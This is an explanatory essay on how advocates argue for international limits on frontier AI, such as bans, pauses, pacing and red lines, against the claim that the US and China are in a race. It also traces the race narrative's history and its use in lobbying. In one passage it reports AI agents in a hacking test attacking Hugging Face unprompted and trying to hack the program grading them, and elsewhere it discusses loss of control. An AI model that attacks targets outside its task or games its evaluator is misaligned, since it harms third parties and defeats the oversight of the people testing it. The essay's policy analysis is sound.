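# How advocates argue for international limits on frontier AI against the claim that there is a race to win

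## What limits are proposed, and what is the race argument against them?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, do much of that work, and Chinese developers compete with them. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, politicians and some of the companies' staff have asked for limits on frontier AI. "Limits" here means any agreed restriction, from a modest slowing to a complete ban. Many of them want limits that bind several countries, above all the United States and China.

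The most common objection to these limits is that a rival will not stop, so we must not slow down. This is the race argument, and it is based on the race narrative, the view that AI is a contest between nations that one of them will win.

Some companies say they want to build superintelligence, AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all mental tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper on the strategy of a race to build superintelligence, defines it in nearly the same way. There is no agreed test for superintelligence, which complicates proposals to ban it.

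Advocates warn most often about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, explained the worry in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He wrote that engineers grow these systems from enormous quantities of data instead of writing them line by line, and can test the results without knowing how they work inside.

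A small version of the problem occurred in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the incident central to his case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, and that they also tried to hack into the program that was grading them. He conceded that nobody was hurt and that the damage was minimal, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. President Trump calls such fears "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

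A second worry is speed. AI systems already write software and analyse experiments for the people building the next generation of AI. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains that if AI systems come to do this research with little human help, each improvement could speed up the next, and capabilities could grow faster than anyone can check them. This is usually called recursive self-improvement.

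Miotti argues that one country's law would not be enough, because even if a brilliant scientist worked out how to control a superintelligent system, nobody could stop another company or country from rushing ahead with an uncontrolled one. The resulting harm would cross borders.

### Ban, pause, pacing, red line

A ban forbids building a certain kind of system. The best-known proposal is the October 2025 statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Less capable AI would stay legal. No test identifies superintelligence in advance, so a treaty would need to limit something else that inspectors can measure.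 The usual candidate is a compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of calculations used to train a model.

A pause halts some or all frontier development for a set time or until stated conditions hold. In a March 2023 open letter, the same institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* lists the letter's other proposals, including dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous system might misbehave. He thinks the extra time would be well spent now.

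Bans and pauses overlap because both can be temporary. The superintelligence ban would lapse once its two conditions were met. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, while leaving today's safe applications in use. In practice, bans and pauses differ mostly in scope. A ban on superintelligence lets developers keep improving their models up to some line, while a general pause stops them from going beyond the current level.

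Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's plan of September 2026 is the most detailed version. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The plan would not ban any particular system, but a developer could not press on until it had taken adequate time to make a model safe and an outsider had confirmed it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published two months later, added legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

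The similarly named *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) makes a milder request. The 1,171 employees of frontier companies who signed it in July asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some of them doubt that anyone should. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic.

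A red line is a specific capability or action that all parties agree not to build or permit. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on such lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its organisers give examples but do not endorse a particular list. Some examples concern what people do with AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what AI systems do, such as the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. A government could respect several of these lines, such as the one against AI that passes itself off as human, and still build ever stronger models as fast as it liked. The race argument therefore has little force against many red lines, though it has a great deal against a ban or a pause.

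### The argument in its holders' words

One of the fuller statements of the race argument is *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025), by Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. McBride and Thierer begin from the fact that the United States leads in AI, and that whoever controls AI and its supply chains stands to gain large strategic advantages. They grant that treaties on nuclear weapons could work, because the aim was clear and the weapons needed parts that were scarce, expensive or hard to move, so inspectors had something to look for. But they argue that an AI inspector would need deep access to models, data and private code, which no competitor would grant.

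They do not accuse treaty advocates of bad faith, and they grant that the moral case for such agreements may be sound. But they write that states "cheat and fail to live up to their legal commitments" when their security or prosperity is at risk, and that agreements on AI safety "will never bind illiberal nations". They consider talks wise, but argue that "it would be foolish for the United States to tie its own hands" because other countries would use the time to "either catch up or potentially even race ahead".

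Their essay concerns AI leadership in general, but others describe much higher stakes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, predicts that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Put together, the argument has five premises.

1. The rival is heading for the same goal.
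2. Whoever arrives first gains lasting dominance.
3. The rival would refuse a deal, or would sign one and cheat.
4. Restraint therefore costs us the lead.
5. Losing is worse than the danger of the technology itself.

A critic can deny any one of these and accept the rest for the sake of argument. Each denial leads to a different case for limits.

### What follows from denying each premise

At the end of 2024, Katzke and Futerman observed that the dominant view in American politics was that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China, which is different from racing to superintelligence. A government can want better factories, better weapons and a larger share of the world market for AI services without wanting a system that outthinks everyone. If that describes China, a ban on superintelligence would require it to give up something it is not pursuing, and the United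 States would have no rival in a race to build it. But goals change, and a country that sees its rival getting close to superintelligence may decide that it wants it too.

The second premise concerns what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals lastingly. Katzke and Futerman set out two conditions superintelligence would have to meet to confer one in military terms. The jump in capability would have to be very rapid, since a gradual improvement would give others time to build their own or to interfere. It would also have to defeat existing deterrents, so that a nuclear-armed state could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. A somewhat better chatbot would meet neither condition. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes the same point by asking questions often left out of talk about the race, such as which capabilities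 the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics should stop mattering. He agrees that the United States cannot simply quit while China continues. But if a lead brings only a temporary advantage, winning would bring less than its promoters promise, and losing a little speed for the sake of safety is tolerable.

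The third premise combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is that China would refuse. McBride and Thierer cite its refusal to sign a non-binding blueprint on military AI. But the signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of frontier models. These signatures don't commit the Chinese government, but they make it harder to assume that it would refuse, and they support the case for asking it to agree if advocates think it might.

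The other claim is that China would cheat. Advocates reply that others could catch it through verification, which lets each party check that the others are keeping an agreement without having to trust them. In Persuasion, Miotti points out that one company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, that one Dutch company builds the machines that make them, and that the largest data centres draw as much power as a small city and show up in satellite images. McBride and Thierer would answer that counting data centres does not reveal what runs inside them.

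Both can be right, because some limits are harder to verify than others. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express objects that Amodei's speed limit would be hard to verify, because from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Embedded evaluators could see how fast the AI was improving itself, but only if Beijing let them in. A cap on how many advanced chips a country may gather in one place is far easier to police from a distance.

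The fourth premise follows from the third when only one side holds back. McBride and Thierer's image of a country tying its own hands fits that case, but it fits a treaty only if the other side breaks it. The leader can still lose ground under a treaty that everyone keeps, because a fixed ceiling lets the follower catch up while the leader waits, whereas a common speed limit keeps the distance between them roughly the same. Amodei relies on the speed-limit case when he claims that coordinated pacing would gain time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". On this view, limits can serve the competitor who is ahead. He would combine pacing with export controls, which are government restrictions on selling advanced chips, chip-making equipment or models abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants stronger protection against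 model theft and against unauthorised distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs.

That also makes the proposal hard to sell to the competitor who is behind. The New Indian Express column notes that Amodei asks the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead. A Chinese official who read the plan would have some reason to see it as an attempt to keep China in second place. Critics in the United States object that the plan would instead help China, as Leavy (2026) does in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

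The fifth premise is easy to accept for anyone who thinks the danger is small, as McBride and Thierer do. They call concern about AI's effect on democracy overblown and think it unlikely that AI will lead to new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. For those who take loss of control seriously, the comparison is much closer. Miotti argues that it is in no country's interest for anyone, including itself, to build a technology that could overpower any government's security forces, which, if true, means that a race to superintelligence has no winner.

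Defenders of racing can answer that if a rival is going to build the technology anyway, restraint only changes who causes the danger, and the rival may be less careful. This is a good answer, and advocates of limits sometimes miss it. Amodei makes this argument when he warns that declining to build AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he says, authoritarian states must not build AI first. He therefore accepts much of the race argument against a pause while campaigning for pacing. His position is coherent, but it depends on the third premise, because the argument fails if the rival would stop too.

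A preprint from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which The New Indian Express' column summarises, shows how the premises interact. Its model has two players and four quantities: the gap in capability between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control (which may exceed the value of winning), and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists at all. Depending on these values, four situations arise:

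- both players pause;
- both players race;
- both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will exploit it;
- the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake.

A larger advantage for the winner shrinks the range in which any agreement is rational, so it matters whether evidence supports the claim that "whoever wins AI, wins." In the fourth situation, the follower is deterred from sprinting by expecting greater harm from a catastrophe, but not by having fewer chips. A model of this kind cannot be used to determine which situation the United States and China are in. It does show that two people can agree that there is a race and still disagree about what to do, because they have put different numbers into the model.

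Some of these denials cannot be combined. Katzke and Futerman accept the second premise and use it against the fifth. They argue that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control. Bauschard similarly asks those who expect AI to override every other source of power why the United States would still control it. Both arguments assume that superintelligence brings an enormous advantage, so someone who argues that it brings no great advantage cannot also use them.

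### Which race?

The word "race" covers two contests, one between companies and one between states. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the first, in which a few lightly regulated firms compete "to win market share and attract investor cash" and China plays no part. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the resulting trap, in which many people at the laboratories think a slowdown may be necessary but no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, also judges that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

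The race among companies and the race between the United States and China need different remedies. A government can end a race among companies in its territory by passing a law that binds them all, and it can send inspectors to check compliance. No authority can bind the United States and China in this way, so a limit between them has to depend on agreement and verification. Amodei's plan separates the two races. His second step covers companies in democracies, which would need government support to make some of their agreements legal, and only his third step extends to China.

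Advocates often answer questions about China by proposing a remedy for companies. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the frontier laboratories to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing. They described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. An agreement among American laboratories might well end the rush that the lawmakers describe, but it would leave Chinese laboratories free to continue. The *Pacing the Frontier* statement treats companies and countries alike in the phrase "each company—and country", although companies face pressure from customers and investors, while countries fear each other's power.

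Opponents of limits also switch between the race among countries and the race among companies. When the heads of several companies backed a joint slowdown in September 2026, Trump told reporters "We're leading China in AI" and said he wanted to keep it that way. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, focused on the companies instead. A firm frightened by its own unreleased models should slow down, he wrote, and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that such a firm had a selfish reason to slow down, because it would face enormous liability if its product enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. If Sacks is right about liability, the companies are freer to slow down than they claim, though his point has no bearing on what China would do in the meantime.

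## Where did the race narrative come from, and how is it used against regulation?

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles took it as a challenge. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS wrote that the United States stood "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and compared the contest to the space race.

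Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is a critical account of the story from there to 2026. It draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a prominent critic of the race narrative. The magazine's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also paid for some of the institutions that shaped American policy.

Sam Altman of OpenAI used the narrative as early as 2017, when, according to The New Yorker, he told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, warned that restrictions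 on innovations such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese competitors.

People were describing AI as a contest before the Chinese plan, though. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles, published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019, for language that presented AI development as a competition, such as "arms race", "Sputnik Moment" or "battle for talent". The number of articles with such language grew, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015. Most of these articles used the language to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to argue for a change or to criticise the framing. The Americans who most often used it to argue for change came from the tech sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. The search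 counted competition between any two parties, including companies, so the 2015 peak doesn't show that Americans were already worried about China.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave the race narrative official standing in 2021. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the commission's warning that America's technological predominance, "the backbone of its economic and military power", was under threat. The commission asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, more federal research money and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment.

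In October 2022, the U.S. government restricted China's access to advanced chips, chip-making equipment and related technical support, and it tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls the 2022 rules a decisive shift because they directly targeted the computing power behind frontier AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the thinking behind them changed. People who had at first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI came to worry about China in particular, both because they thought it likely to misuse the technology and because it might reach AGI first.

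After ChatGPT appeared that November, some officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a decisive strategic advantage. Late in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, though Katzke and Futerman judged soon afterwards that it had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy.

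For a while, the Biden administration regulated American AI developers even though it believed the United States was racing China. Its 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make companies share safety test results with the government before releasing models above a certain capability threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

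### One race, opposite policies

Trump kept the race narrative but revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

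The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di counts more than 90 recommendations in the plan's 23 pages. They include removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, building infrastructure faster and buying more AI for the government, above all for the Defense Department. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* objects that the government now treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

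The two administrations defined winning differently, which explains much of the reversal. If winning means reaching AGI first, every advanced chip that China buys helps it win, so the United States should refuse to sell. Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, selling chips abroad helps the United States win, and Sacks has argued that Chinese AI running on American chips is better than China building its own chips. Sriram Krishnan, another of Trump's advisers, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. Phenomenal World (2025) also attributes the change to American technology businesses, which had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and were looking abroad.

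Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported the disagreement at a single event. The administration was planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China for 15 per cent of the revenue. Amodei said that such sales were "mortgaging our future as a country". AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under control, but saw an opportunity to spread AI based on American technology around the world. Senator Ted Cruz argued that beating China should come before regulating AI. All three could cite the same race in support of their positions, so the race alone cannot determine which chips to sell or what rules to make at home.

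### The race as a lobbying argument

Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and bring it into every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, wider government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* claims that since the mid-2010s mainly people with industry motives have invoked a US–China arms race, and that they have done so to resist regulation. CSET's count supports this only in part, because senators and the Pentagon were also at the top of its list, alongside the tech sector.

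Opponents of California's bill SB 1047 used the race argument against it in 2024. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, was the first American proposal to require companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already argued against AI safety regulation in general, in an essay that called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

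The slogan is true only if safety testing would delay American companies by about as much as they were ahead. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, put that lead at about a year in August 2024, when the legislature was considering the bill. A company can also keep working on its next model while it tests the last one. Opponents could answer that small delays add up over many releases, or that the threat of lawsuits would make developers and investors cautious. Either could be true, but the existence of a rival isn't enough to show it.

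The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were. That objection did not concern China, and other opponents had different complaints, so nobody can tell from the veto how much the China argument contributed. A year later Newsom signed a narrower safety law by the same senator. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) describes a wider split, in which the federal government asserts more control over AI "primarily in the name of winning the geopolitical race with China", while California and New York have enacted laws closer to Biden's approach.

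The industry has since spent much more on making this argument. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about an AI race with China, and its chief executive warned that "a patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would help China surge ahead. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

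In May 2026 Trump cited the race with China when he postponed an executive order on AI, hours before he was due to sign it. The order would have let developers volunteer to show the government their most capable models before release, but would not have required them to do anything. Broadband Breakfast relays a report that the draft gave agencies between 14 and 90 days to look for security risks. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had pushed for the delay.

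Trump still signed an order within two weeks. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) gives the review period as up to 30 days, and *Trump's new AI executive order* (Williams, 2026) confirms that the process is voluntary. The visible effect of the China objection was therefore a short delay and perhaps a shorter review. Fear of AI's hacking abilities, meanwhile, added pressure for a review. *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026) reports growing concern among banks and other institutions about how well the new models find weaknesses in the world's software. Trump's view of the race did not change, and he cited the race again in September when he rejected a slowdown, according to The Straits Times.

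### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives the most developed account of how the race narrative affects regulation. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that the national security benefit of each month gained outweighs any risk that oversight would remove. He asks whether deregulation would deliver the security its supporters promise, and leaves aside whether AI is really an arms race.

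At home, he argues, the race narrative turns a choice with several reasonable answers into a question of national survival, and leniency towards companies then looks like the only patriotic option. His evidence consists mainly of what politicians and companies have said:

- Cruz, announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, said that the way to beat China was to outrace it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".
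- OpenAI told the government that state rules could undermine national security.
- Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.
- Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 testimony warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.
- Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House passed in May 2025, said that the country would otherwise lose the race. The moratorium never became law.

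These examples show that the argument is common and that companies attach it to requests that would benefit them anyway. They are weaker evidence that the argument decides outcomes, since the moratorium failed. Abiri also reports that Democrats use the goal of American leadership to argue for well-designed guardrails, while Republicans use it to warn against overreach.

Second, he claims that the narrative reduces international agreements to statements of principle, because each power avoids binding rules that might restrain it more than its rival. The only binding commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first AI safety summit in 2023, is to meet again. Companies file risk reports under the G7's Hiroshima process voluntarily. In its position paper, China endorses responsible development but warns against any framework that might contain its progress. But other explanations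 are at least as plausible here. The first declarations on a new technology are often vague, and governments in 2023 disagreed about what the danger was. Negotiating records would be better evidence if they showed, for instance, that a delegation struck out a clause because it feared what a rival would do.

Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, where the final rules on generative AI in July 2023 dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict content rules. He concedes that the evidence there is more circumstantial, because the government deliberates in private.

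He argues that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. As evidence against lasting leads, he cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular chatbot leaderboard fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Those figures are old for this field, and a chatbot leaderboard measures only one kind of lead.

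His view that good rules cost little is harder to check. Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, as he notes, and AI developers may not respond to safety rules the way carmakers responded to emission standards. This is the weakest part of his case, and the SB 1047 slogan rested on the opposite assumption.

### Does talk of a race cause racing?

Some critics also argue that the race narrative is self-fulfilling, because Americans who insist that a race is on give China a reason to join it. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the risks of the narrative from those of an actual race, and named cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict among the dangers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that the story of China racing the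 United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". It adds that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the narrative takes hold. The Cambridge essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) argue, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, that the framing's power lies less in its accuracy than in its ability to become self-fulfilling.

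Werner explains that Chinese leaders also hear the warnings American companies address to Washington. If those leaders come to believe that falling behind in AI means permanent subjugation, they could sensibly either rush to catch up or try to stop everyone, for example by disrupting the supply of advanced chips or seizing Taiwan and its chip factories. Either response would confirm American fears and justify more racing.

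Testing this would require evidence that Chinese leaders changed course because of American rhetoric, and most of the available evidence shows them reacting to American actions. Werner points to China's export restrictions on gallium and germanium, two materials used in chips, and to the $47.5 billion semiconductor fund it announced in May 2024. American chip controls explain both at least as well as American speeches do, and the fund was the third in a decade, so China was already funding a chip industry before the American controls of October 2022. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* likewise describes a "snowball effect" of technology controls and Chinese countermeasures. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the American rules, and adapted to those rules by making its models cheaper to train.

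The race narrative helped to produce the controls, so it may still be an indirect cause. On this evidence, however, it led to a drive for self-sufficiency and efficiency rather than a race to superintelligence.

Critics claim both that the race is a fiction and that talking about it could start one, and these claims are in tension. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China is not racing to superintelligence, then nine years of American race talk have so far failed to make it race, which weakens the evidence that such talk is self-fulfilling. He could reply that the warning is about the future, and that talk of AGI became central to American policy only after ChatGPT. Race talk may also have affected the United States first. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from roughly $800 million to $1.8 billion, while contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI were urging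 it to spend more because of China.

Samm Sacks offers more direct evidence. She was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant remarked that its opening line made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, and it concerns the standing of Chinese safety advocates, not the speed of Chinese development. But many such remarks, especially from officials, would considerably strengthen the critics' case.

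Events since 2025 could help separate the effect of race rhetoric from that of export controls, because Trump made the race more prominent while loosening restrictions on chip sales. If Chinese work on AGI sped up as chips became easier to buy, the rhetoric would be the more likely cause. The comparison would be rough, since DeepSeek's success also raised Chinese ambitions. Competitive language also came from Beijing. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies".

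### Is the rivalry real all the same?

Defenders of the race narrative answer that the rivalry is real, and that a claim is not false just because a company has a commercial interest in it. Both points are correct. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh themselves wrote in 2018 that the rhetoric of a race "also reflects real shifts in strategy", including China's ambitions for global leadership in AI. Werner also believes that AI is too powerful to let rivals gain the advantage, and objects only to how companies talk about it.

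Commercial interest is also a poor guide to who is right, because companies on different sides stand to gain. Nvidia would profit from selling chips to China, and Anthropic would face weaker Chinese competitors if nobody sold chips there. Profit doesn't explain the whole history either. Jason Matheny, who was involved in the work behind the 2022 controls, had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked for the National Security Commission.

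In their review of writing on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks report that critics say the narrative exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology firms and defence contractors, and feeds a cycle of militarisation. Only the first criticism bears on whether the narrative is true. The second gives readers a reason to want independent evidence before they believe a company's claims, such as Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project. If the narrative does feed a cycle of militarisation, repeating it is dangerous even where it is accurate.

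Someone can accept that the rivalry exists and still support regulation. In a Hoover Institution paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) treats the race between the superpowers as real and barely controlled. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) summarises his argument that the US leaves its companies unregulated largely because of the contest with China. He concludes that controlling those companies requires an agreement with China first.

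## How do advocates argue that winning the race would not pay?

An agreement with China would last only if it served both governments. Many advocates of limits think it would serve both, because the country that won a race to superintelligence might gain nothing. It might be unable to control the system it had built, or it might provoke a war by coming close to building it. In either case, the country would lose nothing by holding back. This argument could persuade even a government that cares only about its own survival and power.

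Four papers make the case in detail. Their arguments rest on assumptions about what AI could do and what states want, so they cannot show what any government will decide. The papers are also not fully independent. The philosopher Leonard Dung co-wrote three of them, and two of his co-authors on one of those belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### Three dangers on the way to winning

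Katzke and Futerman grant two assumptions to people who favour racing. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that if both are true, the leading state faces three dangers in turn: war, loss of control, and the collapse of its own political system.

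A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the leader finishes. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the war stays limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this danger:

- The rival has not noticed how important superintelligence is, but then there is no race to win.
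- The leader keeps its project secret, which is unlikely given the buildings, electricity and staff involved.
- The rival thinks it may win the race itself, but then the race is so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

Spying makes the leader's position worse. If a rival's spies can steal the leader's system, the lead disappears, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack.

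*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats war as a less certain outcome. Its three risks are being overtaken, starting a war and losing control. The paper notes that governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and that it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres to stop work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an attack would become more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. War could also start through misjudgement, because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and two governments might each expect to win.

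Role-playing games offer some evidence of how people behave in an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game in which players run governments and AI companies. Players rarely got the clean victory that supporters of racing expect. The losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system, players stole each other's models or research secrets in nearly every game, and several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time. This evidence is weak because it consists of what three organisers remember about a game they designed partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk.

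Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely if the assumption behind racing is true, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. Dominance would require a sudden jump in capability. Methods that had controlled weaker systems might then fail, and developers would have little time to invent new ones.

The danger to the political system remains even if the developers keep control of the AI. Whoever gave the AI its orders, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup far easier. This danger matters most to Americans who want to win the race so that democracy survives. A government that rejects checks on its power would find it less troubling, although an autocrat also has reason to fear the person running the project.

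### Would going slower be safer?

Leaving the race would make a country safer only if a slower project were less dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give several reasons to think that speed adds danger. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety work.

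They also argue that much safety research is useful only to developers who can stop. A test that finds a model dangerous achieves little if the developer releases the model anyway for fear of falling behind. Other dangers have no purely technical solution. Even if all AI systems did what their makers intended, someone would still have to keep them from criminals and dictators, and stop companies from gradually handing decisions to machines because their competitors had done so. The laws and treaties needed for this take time to negotiate, and faster AI research doesn't speed up the negotiations much.

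Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models, both to study and to use as assistants, so a slowdown would also hold back safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be partly true. The objection weakens the case for a pause in which nobody does anything useful with existing models, but it applies less to a slowdown that gives researchers longer with each new model, as pacing would.

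### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

A government that believed all this might still race if it expected its rival to. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, helps show when it would.

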